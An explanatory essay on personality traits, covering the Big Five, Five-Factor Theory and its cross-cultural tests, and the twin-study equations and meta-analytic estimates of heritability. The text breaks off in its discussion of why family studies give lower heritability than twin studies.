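# The biological and genetic grounding of personality traits

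## What a personality trait is taken to be

A personality trait is a relatively stable way in which people differ in how they think, feel and act. Talkativeness and a tendency to worry are examples. Psychologists now agree fairly well on how to describe traits, but much less on what a trait is. Some hold that traits are inherited tendencies, rooted in biology, that cause behaviour. Others use a trait word only to summarise what a person has done, and treat the causes as a separate question. The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1927) was already complaining in *Concepts of Trait and Personality* that investigators eager to measure traits paid only occasional attention to theory.

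### The Big Five

Most researchers describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five. Extraverts talk and smile a lot. Agreeable people give way and help others, while disagreeable people brag and bully. Conscientious people are thorough and neat, and finish what they start. People high in neuroticism become distressed easily, so an unanswered message that a calmer person would forget may keep them awake. People high in openness to experience go to museums and like to philosophise. Each trait is a scale, and everyone falls somewhere on it, so "extravert" is a loose name for someone towards one end.

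The five factors came out of two lines of work, whose history McCrae and John tell in *An Introduction to the Five-Factor Model and Its Applications*. One began with the dictionary. Speakers will probably have coined a word for any difference between people that matters socially, so a list of trait words should cover the important differences. Allport and Odbert counted some 4,500 such words in English. Raymond Cattell grouped them by meaning and built rating scales from the groups. In 1961 Tupes and Christal analysed observers' ratings on 35 of these scales in eight samples and kept finding the same five clusters.

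The other line began with questionnaires. Toomela (2025), in *If Gordon Allport was right*, quotes two items from a standard one, the NEO Personality Inventory: "I really enjoy talking to people" and "I do not get much pleasure from chatting with people." Respondents choose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" (0 points) to "strongly agree" (4 points). The scorer reverses the points for the second item, since agreeing with it indicates introversion, and then adds up the points for all the extraversion items. Researchers also ask friends and spouses to describe the same person on such forms. Their ratings agree substantially, though far from perfectly, with the person's own.

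Factor analysis is the statistical method that turns these answers into a handful of traits. The analyst starts from a table showing how strongly each item correlates with every other. People who call themselves tidy also tend to call themselves punctual, while neither answer says much about whether they like parties. The analyst then looks for a few dimensions, the factors, that would reproduce the table. With five factors the model is:

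x_ij = λ_j1 F_i1 + λ_j2 F_i2 + … + λ_j5 F_i5 + e_ij

Here x_ij is person i's answer to item j, F_i1 to F_i5 are that person's positions on the five factors, each λ (a "loading") is the weight of a factor in that item, and e_ij is the part of the answer that the factors don't explain. Suppose the answers and factors are on a standard scale, and none of the factors or unexplained parts correlate with one another. Then two items that depend only on the same single factor, with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In an actual analysis, the correlations are known and the analyst uses them to estimate the loadings.

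Many different sets of loadings reproduce the table equally well, just as a map's grid can be laid at any angle over the same ground. So specialists who accept all five factors still argue over whether extraversion is mainly dominance or lies about midway between dominance and warmth. There is firmer support for the number of factors. McCrae and Costa analysed 80 pairs of adjectives in one sample of self-descriptions and another of descriptions by peers. The two samples matched almost perfectly with five factors but did not match with more or fewer. German adjectives gave nearly the same five factors as English ones. Chinese adjectives also gave five, though these did not correspond one to one with the English set. McCrae and John regard the number as a plain empirical fact, like the number of continents.

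### Differences between people, and what is inside one

That procedure depends on differences between people. If everyone in a town were equally conscientious, the town's data would show no conscientiousness factor, although every resident would still pay bills on time and something in each of them would presumably still cause this. McCrae and John explain in a footnote that by the "structure" of traits they mean how traits vary together across individuals, not how anything is organised within an individual.

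Personality can vary along different dimensions within a person than between people. During mania, patients with bipolar disorder look like extreme extraverts, and during depression they look like introverts, so the two moods are opposite ends of one dimension within a patient. Across people, however, a lasting tendency to depression is associated with neuroticism, a separate dimension from extraversion. McCrae and John found it hard to see how one brain mechanism could produce one dimension within a person and two between people.

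A total score also loses a lot of information about the person. Someone who answers "neutral" to both items about talking scores 4 (2 + 2), and so does someone who strongly agrees both that they love talking and that they dislike chatting (4 + 0). Toomela found many such contradictory answers in two Estonian studies, of 870 and 1,423 people. He argues that carelessness doesn't explain them, because they varied systematically with whether an item mentioned a particular situation. He sides with Allport, who thought that traits common to everyone describe only an "abstract average person". The evidence doesn't require so strong a conclusion. Contradictory answers are a good reason to be cautious about what a middling score means for one respondent, but they don't change the correlations across thousands of respondents.

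The agreement on the Big Five is about description. Revelle (1995) wrote in *Personality Processes* that the consensus was about how many dimensions are useful for describing people, and did not extend to any causal basis for them.

### Three readings of "Ana is conscientious"

Take a bookkeeper called Ana, who files accounts before the deadline, checks her figures twice and answers letters the same day. Her friends call her conscientious. In *Personality and Social Psychology*, Krahe points out that in ordinary life such a label lets people expect conscientious behaviour of her with some consistency, within limits that situations set. But her friends' claim can be understood in more than one way, and the differences show once her life changes. Suppose she spends four months in hospital with nothing to file, and then joins a small firm where nobody sets deadlines or checks her work.

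On the summary reading, describing someone as having a trait summarizes how they have acted. In *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, Buss and Craik (1983) take "Mary is arrogant" to mean that, over some period of observation, Mary performed many arrogant acts relative to a norm for acts of that kind. To find out which acts count toward a trait, they asked students to think of, for example, the most dominant people they knew and write down things those people had done. They reduced the answers to 100 acts for each of six traits, and other judges rated how good an example each act was. The judges rated doing the dishes readily after dinner as a very good example of agreeableness and arriving on time for a meeting as a poor one.

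Conscientiousness was not among the six, but the same method easily applies to it. An observer would count Ana's conscientious acts over a few weeks and compare her total with other people's. If it is high, the observer can forecast that it will stay high, as an insurer forecasts claims from past claims, but the forecast doesn't explain why. The count drops to almost nothing during the hospital months, so Ana is not conscientious in that period, though she still counts as conscientious for the year before. The observer can only extrapolate to how she will act at the new firm.

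On this reading, the evidence for the claim is a good record of acts, but the acts are hard to sort by trait. Ratings of how well each act exemplified a trait were mostly very reliable when averaged over a panel, but individual judges agreed only modestly (the average correlation between two judges ranged from 0.12 for agreeableness to 0.44 for quarrelsomeness). Angleitner and Demtröder (1988) repeated the study in Germany with translated acts and reported in *Acts and dispositions* that many acts were excellent examples of more than one trait. If Ana stays late to finish a colleague's accounts, the act could count towards conscientiousness or agreeableness, and someone has to decide which before there is a total to compare.

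On the dispositional reading, the sentence is about what Ana would do. A disposition is a property described by what its bearer would do under given conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it, and it is fragile even while no one touches it. In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) applied this idea to character. For Ryle, a vain man is one who talks about himself, seeks out prominent people and dismisses criticism whenever the occasion arises, and he need not have a particular feeling of vanity first.

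Ryle distinguished two kinds of "because". A glass broke because a stone hit it, which names an event as the cause. It also broke because it was brittle, which names no second event but places the breakage under a general rule about how the glass behaves. In the same way, a man passes the salt because he heard his neighbour ask, and also because he is polite. Ryle held that the second answer explains something without pointing to a hidden cause, whereas Buss and Craik held that trait words explain nothing.

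Ana had nothing to file during her months in hospital, so her failure to file then is not evidence about her conscientiousness. If she would have filed on time given the chance, she was conscientious throughout. *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*, by another philosopher, Alston, makes the point more exact. Calling someone cooperative means that the person complies with a large share of reasonable requests, over a representative range of them. The relevant measure is acts per opportunity rather than the acts per week that a simple tally counts.

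The new firm tests whether Ana is conscientious, because there she has opportunities and no supervision. If her books fall behind, her friends were entitled to say at most that she is conscientious when someone is checking. On this reading, even a long record from one office is weak evidence. The relevant evidence is her behaviour under deliberately varied conditions, such as with and without deadlines, when she is tired, and when nobody will ever know what she did.

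On the causal reading, which Allport shared in some form, "conscientious" names something in Ana that makes her act as she does. The biographical sketch *Gordon Allport* quotes his definition of a personal disposition as "a generalized neuropsychic structure", peculiar to the individual, that makes many different stimuli equivalent and starts and guides behaviour. He adopted the word "disposition" because readers thought that by "trait" he meant something observers see or tests measure. Confusingly, he used it for an inner structure, which Ryle's use of the term avoids. Dewey (2007) retells Allport's example of a person obsessed with a communist conspiracy, in whom many different things set off the same fear and hatred. For Ana, the equivalent stimuli might be an unpaid invoice, a promise to a friend and a half-packed suitcase, each of which strikes her as something left undone.

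The categorical basis of a disposition is the underlying structure that gives a thing that disposition. For a glass's fragility, it is the way the molecules are bonded. A mechanism is a set of organised parts and operations inside a system that produce its behaviour. When a glass is struck, for example, stress gathers at a tiny flaw, the bonds at the flaw's tip break, the load shifts to the next bonds, and the crack spreads. Someone can know that a glass is fragile without knowing its structure or how it cracks. Alston added that when we call a thing fragile, we assume that something stable in its make-up is responsible, without specifying what. Philosophers dispute how much that assumption commits us to.

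Buss and Craik themselves compared brittleness with dominance in people. A brittle object shatters, and its molecular structure explains why. A dominant person takes charge after an accident, and the causal account they give is "genes, roles". The cause of Ana's carefulness could therefore be a social role she grew into. According to Dewey, Allport thought of traits as learned, so someone can believe that traits have inner causes without believing that those causes are innate.

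The main attraction of the causal reading is that its prediction for Ana depends on what caused her careful work. If the cause was fear of her old manager, her carefulness should fade at the new firm. If it was discomfort at leaving things undone, her carefulness should survive the move and turn up in forms nobody has yet recorded, such as a filing system she invents because the firm has none. Two bookkeepers with identical records could therefore behave differently as soon as they work unsupervised.

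Of the three readings, only the causal one allows a person to have a trait while rarely acting on it. Suppose medication leaves Ana so drowsy that she misses deadlines week after week. By Alston's test, it would be a contradiction to call her very conscientious while she lets most of her opportunities go by. He observed that needs and abilities are different, since a crack shot who owns no pistol is still a crack shot, and a person may badly need company yet never seek it for fear of rejection. If conscientiousness is an inner state of that sort, drowsiness could block its effects and leave the state intact. But then behaviour alone can no longer refute the claim that someone is conscientious, because a defender can always blame some obstacle. To make the claim testable, a researcher needs a way to detect the state apart from the acts it supposedly explains. It would be even better to change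 the state and see whether the invoices, the promises and the suitcase all change together.

McCrae and John viewed traits as real entities with causal effects, and noted that trait psychologists since Allport had assumed that traits have a physiological basis. They conceded that no physiological theory at the time was entirely persuasive or covered all five factors. McCrae and Costa later developed the view fully in Five-Factor Theory, which treats traits as biologically based "basic tendencies".

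Genetic and brain-imaging findings do not by themselves settle the matter in favour of the causal reading. Buss and Craik also expected causes, and named genetics and biology among the places to look for them; they denied only that a trait word refers to those causes. Ryle's brittle glass likewise has a molecular structure, but on his view "brittle" does not refer to it. Both sides could therefore accept a link between genes and conscientiousness. The evidence would support the causal reading only if it pointed to something that differs from person to person and produces the varied acts we group under one trait name.

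## Traits as basic tendencies in Five-Factor Theory

The five-factor model describes how ratings fall into five groups when people rate themselves or others on many traits. McCrae and Costa (2008), in *Empirical and Theoretical Status of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, write that the model is not a theory of personality, since it doesn't explain how traits work in daily life, how people understand themselves or how they adapt to a culture. They set out Five-Factor Theory in 1996 to try to explain these things. Its central claim is that traits are biologically based properties of a person that affect the rest of the personality but aren't affected by it.

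Someone can accept the Five-Factor Model and reject Five-Factor Theory. The psychologist Robert Hogan worked with the five factors but thought that trait words were categories people use to evaluate one another, and that they reflect how much status and acceptance a person has won. Someone could also change the number of traits and keep most of the theory, because only one of its 16 postulates mentions the five factors. McCrae and Costa, who proposed the theory, don't try to derive the number five. They point out that special relativity relies on the speed of light without explaining why light has that speed.

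### The parts of the system

In Five-Factor Theory, biological bases such as genes and brain structures give rise to basic tendencies, which are abstract psychological potentials. Basic tendencies include the Big Five and their narrower components, as well as intelligence and musical ability.

Characteristic adaptations are what a person acquires as basic tendencies interact with particular surroundings: habits, skills, beliefs, attitudes, interests and roles. (Colin DeYoung's later Cybernetic Big Five Theory uses the same phrase in a different sense.) In McCrae and Costa's example, a man speaks Hindi because he has the inborn human capacity for language and grew up in India. A woman's habit of smiling at strangers may combine inborn agreeableness with an upbringing in America, where such smiles are considered appropriate. Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023) write in *Conceptual and methodological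 issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* that a wide circle of friends is a sign of extraversion, not a trait itself. A society that forbids women to have male friends makes their circles smaller without making the women less extraverted.

The self-concept is the part of these adaptations made up of people's beliefs about themselves. External influences range from cultural norms to the immediate situation. The objective biography is everything a person does and experiences. The table applies the scheme to Ana, the bookkeeper from the previous section.

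| Component | In Ana's case | What acts on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Biological bases | Whatever in her genes and brain underlies her conscientiousness | Maturation, and outside events such as injury or medication |
| Basic tendencies | Her conscientiousness | Biological bases only |
| Characteristic adaptations | Her habit of checking figures twice | Basic tendencies, surroundings and earlier adaptations |
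| Self-concept | Her belief that she is a careful person | Her traits, and what she sees herself do |
| External influences | Her firm's deadlines | The wider world, and her own choices about where to work |
| Objective biography | The accounts she filed last Friday | The adaptations that the situation calls up, and the situation itself |

Five-Factor Theory differs from most other personality theories in how it treats basic tendencies, which include traits. It holds that a person's parents, culture and past conduct can all change what she does and how she sees herself, but cannot directly change how conscientious she is. Behavior can still affect other parts of the system. For example, an extravert joins clubs, and the clubs bring more invitations, which strengthen her social skills and her view of herself as sociable. According to the theory, none of this changes her extraversion.

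Traits also affect behavior only indirectly. Over the years, a trait shapes a person's adaptations, such as habits, and a situation then activates some of them. If Ana is conscientious and files on time, her conscientiousness is a remote cause, while her habit and the deadline are more immediate ones. This is one reason traits predict single acts poorly. McCrae and Costa argue that a trait's small influence on each act adds up over a lifetime, so traits predict long-run patterns well.

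Five-Factor Theory uses the need for closure to illustrate how a trait leads to characteristic adaptations. People with a strong need for closure seize on the first credible answer to a question and then stick to it, and they tend to be low in openness. They feel little need for change or uncertainty, so they come to prefer a simple and familiar world. They learn from experience that tradition, convention and stereotypes supply ready answers that need little thought, and they start to think of themselves as conservative and down-to-earth. They then look for like-minded friends and spouses, who won't challenge their beliefs and so help to maintain the habit. By this stage low openness has produced preferences, an ideology, a self-image and a social circle, all characteristic adaptations. In another society the same low openness might attach itself to different ready answers, such as party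 doctrine in place of church teaching.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence cited for it is a correlation between two questionnaires. The same correlation would appear if a strict upbringing had taught people to want quick answers, which then made them less open, or if the questionnaires partly measured the same thing. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to follow children for years and see whether low openness came first.

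### Where traits come from and how they change

Under the original postulate on origin, traits are endogenous, meaning they arise from within the organism and experience doesn't shape them directly. Under a companion postulate on development, traits reach mature form in adulthood and are stable thereafter. Both postulates were later revised.

Many readers took "stable" to mean that nobody's personality changes after about 30, but McCrae and Costa say they never meant this. In 1992 they estimated that about three-fifths of the variation in traits was stable across adult life. After later studies spanning more than 40 years, they raised this to perhaps four-fifths, allowing for measurement error. The same studies showed that average levels of all five traits keep changing slowly after 30. The revised postulate says that traits develop through intrinsic maturation, mostly in the first third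 of life but continuing afterwards, and through other biological processes. It still excludes life experience as a cause. If a man becomes more conscientious between 20 and 35, then under the theory the cause is biological, not his job or mortgage.

The postulate on origin had to change because some outside events do alter personality. In the nineteenth century, an accident drove a metal rod through the brain of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker, and his personality changed dramatically. Psychiatric medication and successful therapy for depression can also shift people's trait scores. Under the new wording, outside events can alter traits if they affect the traits' biological bases.

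The rod and the drugs fit this wording easily, but therapy is harder to accommodate because a therapist works by talking. Proponents of the theory answer that depression is a brain disease, that therapy can cure it, and that the cure then changes the patient's trait levels. But any experience with a lasting effect changes the brain, as learning to ride a bicycle does. If every such change counted, the postulate would no longer exclude anything, because a divorce that made someone permanently more anxious would also have worked through the brain. Proponents need to say which brain changes affect the basis of a trait and which merely store a new habit, but they can't do this until someone knows what the basis is.

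McCrae does not expect therapy to change traits much. In a talk reported by the Johns Hopkins News-Letter in *Psychologist discusses research behind personality theory* (2015), he compared good psychotherapy to teaching diabetics to manage their disease. Patients gain skills and insights that reduce the trouble their personality causes them. In the theory's terms, they acquire better adaptations without changing their traits.

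### The authors' case for the theory

Five-Factor Theory began as an attempt to explain why personality traits are so stable in adulthood. Adults go through marriages, divorces, illnesses, wars and career changes, yet when psychologists test the same people decades apart, those who were more extraverted or more anxious than their peers mostly still are. Ratings by other observers show the same pattern, so it isn't just people repeating an old opinion of themselves. McCrae and Costa, who proposed the theory, found it hard to see how experience could form traits and then change them so little for 40 years.

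McCrae and Costa also drew on evidence from families. Twin studies suggested that about half of the variation in trait scores is genetic, and that growing up in the same home makes children hardly more alike. Habits and beliefs, by contrast, clearly depend on upbringing and change with age. McCrae and Costa concluded that traits must be different in kind from anything a person learns.

That inference goes beyond the findings. Traits could also stay stable because most adults stay in similar work among similar people. If genes account for half of the variation, something else accounts for the other half, and studies that look for direct effects of experience have found some evidence against the theory. Proponents of the theory also cite research on personality in other cultures, which doesn't depend on comparing relatives.

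### Tests across cultures

If traits depend only on biology, and all humans share one genome, then traits should fall into the same five groups everywhere. This prediction was risky when the theory appeared, because generations of anthropologists had assumed that culture forms character. One sceptic wrote in 1996 that other cultures and languages were unlikely to produce five factors, or any that resembled those of middle-class Americans. Researchers later translated McCrae and Costa's questionnaire, the NEO inventory, into more than 40 languages.

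In *Universal features of personality traits from the observer's perspective* (2005), college students in 50 cultures each chose a man or woman they knew well and described that person on a third-person version of the questionnaire, producing descriptions of 11,985 people. Separate factor analyses clearly reproduced the American structure in most cultures and a recognisable version of it in all of them. This is strong evidence against the sceptic's prediction.

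The theory also predicts similar age trends everywhere, because it treats maturation as common to the human species. McCrae and colleagues compared age groups among 5,085 people aged 14 and over in Germany, Britain, Spain, the Czech Republic and Turkey. In each country, adolescents were less conscientious than middle-aged and older adults, as they are in the United States. Age differences in China also resembled the American ones, even though older Chinese people had lived through the Cultural Revolution. In the 50-culture study, age differences followed the earlier pattern for three of the five factors.

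One result appears to conflict with Five-Factor Theory. McCrae and colleagues compared Chinese students in Hong Kong with Chinese students in Canada. Recent immigrants to Canada had personality profiles much like those of the students in Hong Kong, but ethnic Chinese students born in Canada were more like Canadians of European descent, especially in openness and agreeableness. Since the immigrants and the Canadian-born students had broadly similar ancestry, growing up in Canada seems to explain the difference. McCrae and Costa accept that this is important evidence against their theory if other studies replicate it.

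The evidence for a universal structure also has other possible explanations. A translated questionnaire can reveal only the dimensions its questions cover. Researchers in Hong Kong wrote their own inventory, with scales for concepts such as concern for "face" and thrift. When they analysed it together with a short form of the NEO and extracted six factors, the sixth, Interpersonal Relatedness, consisted entirely of the Chinese scales. When they extracted five, these scales fell under the usual factors, with face under neuroticism and thrift under conscientiousness. McCrae and Costa take the five-factor result to show that the model already has room for Chinese concepts. They add that if a culture had a factor of its own, they would probably class it as a characteristic adaptation. That makes it hard for any newly discovered factor to count against the theory.

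The choice of raters may also matter. Toomela reports that the NEO inventory gives a less differentiated structure among people who group things by everyday experience than among those who group them by abstract category. Asked why a carrot goes with a potato, people in the first group say that both grow in a field, while people in the second say that both are vegetables. Toomela attributes abstract grouping largely to formal education. All the raters in the 50-culture study were college students, so their shared schooling could explain some of the uniformity.

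Brent Roberts and colleagues attribute the age trends to social roles. People everywhere have to find partners, raise children and hold down work, and every society encourages the agreeableness and conscientiousness that these tasks require. McCrae and Costa reply that evolution could have built the same changes into human maturation, because adults who became more responsible raised more surviving children. They also cite a finding that new parents don't become more conscientious than people who stay childless, though Roberts and colleagues hold that what matters is commitment to a role, which can begin before the role itself. Evidence from countries where people take on adult duties early could help decide between the two explanations, since earlier personality maturation there would support the role explanation and maturation at the usual age would support the biological one.

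Even a universal trait structure would be weak evidence about whether culture can change a person's level on a trait. Similarly, children who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at spelling too, even in countries with very different schools, but schools still affect both skills. The Canadian comparison concerns levels, so it is more directly relevant to the theory's most controversial claim.

Allik and colleagues warn that two cultures may differ in their scores without differing in traits, because each questionnaire item reflects both an underlying trait and some acquired habit. Few people in the Philippines said they enjoy roller coasters, but this was because the country has few of them, so it doesn't show that Filipinos dislike excitement. Similarly, people who stopped going to large parties during the COVID-19 pandemic did not become introverts as a result.

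This argument could be used to explain away any contrary result, but Allik and colleagues also describe a test that could count against the theory. Some items are better indicators of extraversion than others. If living in Canada raised extraversion itself, scores should rise most on the best indicators, whatever their topic. If scores rise only on questions about parties, living in Canada has changed a habit rather than the trait. Allik and colleagues use such tests to argue that the theory turned a vague question about personality and culture into a hypothesis that evidence can refute. That seems right for differences between cultures, though the exception for experiences that alter the brain still needs a limit.

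### Whether basic tendencies explain anything

Basic tendencies are odd causes to propose. McCrae and Costa describe traits as deeper psychological entities that neither an observer nor the person who has them can perceive, only infer from behaviour and experience. They reject Buss and Craik's view that traits are patterns of behaviour. They also distinguish traits from the plans, skills and desires that lead to such patterns, which they class as characteristic adaptations. They attribute traits to genes and brain structures but say that the precise mechanisms are "not yet specified".

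The philosophical psychologist Simon Boag thinks that traits of this kind only rename the behaviour they are meant to explain. In *Explanation in personality psychology*, Boag (2011) borrows the term "verbal magic" for naming a kind of event and then treating the name as its cause. For example, saying that one factory makes more goods than another because it is more productive only restates the difference in output. He is criticising McCrae and Costa's 1995 defence of trait explanations, which defined traits as tendencies to show consistent patterns of thought, feeling and action.

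His argument relies on the rule that we must be able to describe a cause without mentioning its effect. A tendency fails this test because it is always a tendency to do something. If we explain Ana's careful work by her tendency to work carefully, our description of the cause already includes the effect. A glass's fragility also fails, since "fragile" just means "liable to break". The bonding of the glass's molecules passes, because a physicist can describe the bonds even if the glass never breaks.

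The 1995 defence rejected the obvious solution, which is to define a trait as the brain structure that produces the tendency. It argued that the same traits might in principle occur in Martians with an entirely different nervous system, and that no dissection would ever find the tendency to seek novelty among a brain's neurons. Boag concludes that a trait conceived this way has no describable properties of its own, and that the theory might as well invoke a soul.

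McCrae and Costa had anticipated part of the objection, granting that it may be circular to explain a pattern of aggressive acts by a trait of aggressiveness alone. But they thought a trait explanation becomes useful when it has "surplus meaning", that is, when it supports inferences beyond the behaviour already observed. If a man tells us that he is cheerful and high-spirited, we can infer that he is extraverted and guess, with better than even odds, that he would like a job in sales. Boag accepts the prediction but denies that it explains anything, because someone who has seen behaviours A, B and C occur together may correctly predict D without knowing why they occur together.

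Boag is right that prediction isn't explanation, but he goes too far when he says that there could be no evidence for these traits apart from consistent behaviour. Calling Ana conscientious in the theory's sense also implies that an identical twin raised elsewhere would probably resemble her, and that a different upbringing would have left her about as conscientious as she is. A new name for her filing habits would imply neither. *Global traits are not vacuous*, a reply to two other critics, similarly argues that broad traits can't be completely circular because they have implications that may be false.

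Even if all these implications were true, they would show only that something stable and partly inherited lies behind Ana's behaviour, not what it is or whether it is one thing or many. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel similarly inferred hereditary factors from the appearance of pea plants without knowing what the factors were made of. But he could specify that a plant carries two factors for each character and passes on one of them, which let him work out the proportions of tall and short offspring. Five-Factor Theory has no comparably definite account of what a basic tendency does between the genes and the habit.

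Boag himself sees no logical obstacle to treating traits as causes, provided that researchers identify properties that a trait has independently of behaviour and offer a plausible mechanism. The theory's later programme for causal research has much the same aims. McCrae and Sutin (2018), in *A Five‐Factor Theory Perspective on Causal Analysis*, divide the work into three questions: how biological structures lead to trait levels, how traits and environments produce what people acquire, and how all of this combines with a situation to produce behaviour. They describe the theory as "a broad but largely blank template" for such research. This is a modest answer to the charge of circularity. The template isn't circular, because researchers can fill it in, but it isn't yet an explanation, and McCrae and Sutin expect that work to take a very long time. Later the same year, Boag (2018), in *Personality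 Dynamics, Motivation, and the Logic of Explanation*, still criticised latent-trait approaches as circular.

Researchers can't easily do experiments on traits. According to *A Framework for Causality in Personality*, McCrae and Sutin assume that each of the five factors has its own biological source, which affects all the behaviours belonging to that trait and no others. An experimenter could test this by changing the source, but the paper observes that within this framework it is very hard even to imagine what would make an unconscientious person conscientious. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people who already differ, especially twins and adopted children, whose family histories help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

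## Twin, family and adoption estimates of heritability

If Ana and her mother are both careful with their accounts, Ana may have inherited genes that make people careful, or she may have picked up the habit at home. An ordinary family can't show which, because the parents who pass on their genes usually bring up the child as well. Researchers therefore compare relatives who share genes and homes to different degrees. Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, fraternal twins are no more closely related than other siblings, and adoptive siblings share a home but not ancestry.

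These comparisons yield an estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. A heritability of 0.40 for conscientiousness means that genetic differences are associated with 40% of the variance in scores, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the average. It doesn't mean that 40% of any one person's conscientiousness comes from their genes. Heritability can also change if the population does.

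McCrae and Costa's case for Five-Factor Theory relied on findings from twin, family and adoption studies that about half of the variance in traits is genetic and that sharing a home makes children hardly more alike. Both findings have held up fairly well, but the genetic estimate depends a lot on which relatives researchers compare and who fills in the questionnaires.

### The twin equations

The standard twin model divides the variance of a trait into four shares that add up to 1:

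- a² is the additive genetic share, from gene variants whose effects simply add together.
- d² is the non-additive genetic share, from variants whose effect depends on which other variants a person has.
- c² is the share due to the shared environment, meaning environmental influences that make members of one family alike.
- e² is the share due to the non-shared environment, which covers everything else that makes members of one family differ, including errors of measurement.

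If r_MZ is the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins, then:

r_MZ = a² + d² + c²

r_DZ = ½a² + ¼d² + c²

e² = 1 − r_MZ

A correlation of 1 would mean that both twins in every pair had the same score, and 0 would mean that they were no more alike than strangers. Identical twins share all their genes and their home, so only the influences measured by e² can make them differ.

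The fractions for fraternal twins come from the way parents pass on genes. Everyone has two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent. Fraternal twins have a one-in-two chance of receiving the same copy from their mother, and the same chance with their father, so on average they share half of the additive effects. A dominance effect depends on the pair of copies a person has, so fraternal twins share it only if they received the same copy from each parent. The chance of that is ½ × ½ = ¼.

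Other non-additive effects, called epistasis, depend on combinations of variants at several places in the genome. If an effect needs five particular variants together, identical twins would share it fully, but fraternal twins would share only about (½)⁵, or 3%, of it. The ¼ in the equation is therefore too high for larger combinations.

A parent passes on only one of their two copies of each gene, so parents and children share no dominance effects. Their correlation should therefore be ½a² plus any effect of their shared environment. For this reason, geneticists distinguish narrow heritability, which is a² alone, from broad heritability, which is a² + d².

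### An example with invented numbers

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.46 on a conscientiousness scale and fraternal twins at 0.20. If we leave out d² and subtract the second equation from the first, we get a² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ), a shortcut known as Falconer's formula. Here it gives 2 × (0.46 − 0.20) = 0.52. That can't be right, because identical twins share all their genes and still correlate at only 0.46. The same calculation puts the shared environment's share of variance at −0.06, which is also impossible.

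The trouble is that these fraternal twins are less than half as alike as the identical ones. Additive genes alone would make them exactly half as alike, and a shared home would narrow the difference. Non-additive effects would widen it. So we can put d² back and set c² to zero instead:

a² + d² = 0.46

½a² + ¼d² = 0.20

Multiplying the second line by four gives 2a² + d² = 0.80, and subtracting the first line gives a² = 0.34. Then d² = 0.12 and e² = 0.54.

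We had to assume that c² was zero, since two correlations can't determine three unknown shares. If c² were 0.05, the same correlations would give a² = 0.19 and d² = 0.22. The total genetic share would fall only from 0.46 to 0.41, but more than half of it would be non-additive. An ordinary twin study therefore estimates the total genetic share fairly reliably, but not the additive part of it. To estimate that part more reliably, researchers need data on other kinds of relatives.

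### What the studies find when pooled

The main summary of this research is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. Vukasović and Bratko (2015), in *Heritability of personality*, found 134 studies with 190 results that might be independent. They kept the 62 results that came from self-reports, used a suitable genetic design, reported the necessary statistics and did not reuse another study's sample. These results cover more than 100,000 people.

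The average heritability was 0.40. It stayed about the same after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of studies with positive results to be published more often. It did not differ significantly between men and women, or between studies that used different models of personality. It did differ by type of relative, at 0.47 in twin studies and 0.22 in family and adoption studies.

In *Heritability of Personality*, Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić (2017) pooled the same studies' correlations between relatives. The second column of the table lists the components of each correlation under the model.

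| Pair | Expected correlation | Pooled correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins reared together | a² + d² + c² | 0.47 | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Fraternal twins reared together | ½a² + ¼d² + c² | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| Identical twins reared apart | a² + d² | 0.45 | 0.27 to 0.62 |
| Fraternal twins reared apart | ½a² + ¼d² | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.28 |
| Mother and child | ½a² + c² | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
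| Father and child | ½a² + c² | 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.16 |

The real figures for twins reared together are almost the same as the invented ones and lead to the same problem. Falconer's formula gives a heritability of 0.54, which is higher than the identical twins' correlation. Doubling the parent–child correlations gives only 0.28 for mothers and 0.26 for fathers.

Adopted children offer the most direct test of the shared environment because, under the model, the correlation between two unrelated children raised in one home equals c². *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together* (Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues, 1988) cites an adoption study by Sandra Scarr and colleagues in which personality correlations were low in all families but higher between biological relatives. Adoptive siblings correlated at 0.07 and adoptive parents and children at 0.04, compared with 0.20 for biological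 siblings and 0.15 for biological parents and children.

The heritability of personality is typical of human traits. Bratko and colleagues compare it with a review of nearly all published twin studies, which covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. They also note that most of the personality samples come from Western Europe, North America and Australia, so the heritability of personality in Africa and South America is uncertain.

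### Why family studies give about half the twin figure

Bratko and colleagues take non-additive effects most seriously as an explanation. Twin studies estimate broad heritability, while parent–child comparisons can estimate only narrow heritability, so the two estimates should differ if non-additive effects are large. The pooled correlations fit this explanation fairly well. Doubling the parent–child correlations gives an a² of about 0.27. If c² is zero and identical twins correlate at 0.47, d² must be about 0.20. The model then predicts a fraternal twin correlation of ½ × 0.27 + ¼ × 0.20, or 0.185, compared with the observed 0.20.

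A good fit doesn't prove that genes interact. To show that directly, geneticists would have to find the genes, which is very hard when each one has a tiny effect. Ordinary siblings are also a problem for this explanation. They are as closely related as fraternal twins, so they should also correlate at about 0.20. But Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues (2025), in *Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction Are Higher*, report that siblings in typical studies correlate at 0.15 or less. Being twins, or just being the same age, seems to make siblings slightly more similar.

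Age is a plausible explanation. Twins fill in the questionnaire at the same age, whereas a parent may be 45 and the child 17. Tellegen and colleagues suggest that a trait may show itself differently at different ages, for genetic or environmental reasons. If the genes that influence whether a teenager does her homework are partly different from those that influence whether her mother pays bills early, parents and children will be less alike than their shared genes would suggest. Siblings are closer in age, and in some studies they do correlate slightly more than parents and children.

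The gap could also mean that the twin estimate is too high. If parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and this affects their personalities, the heritability estimate will wrongly include the effect of that treatment.

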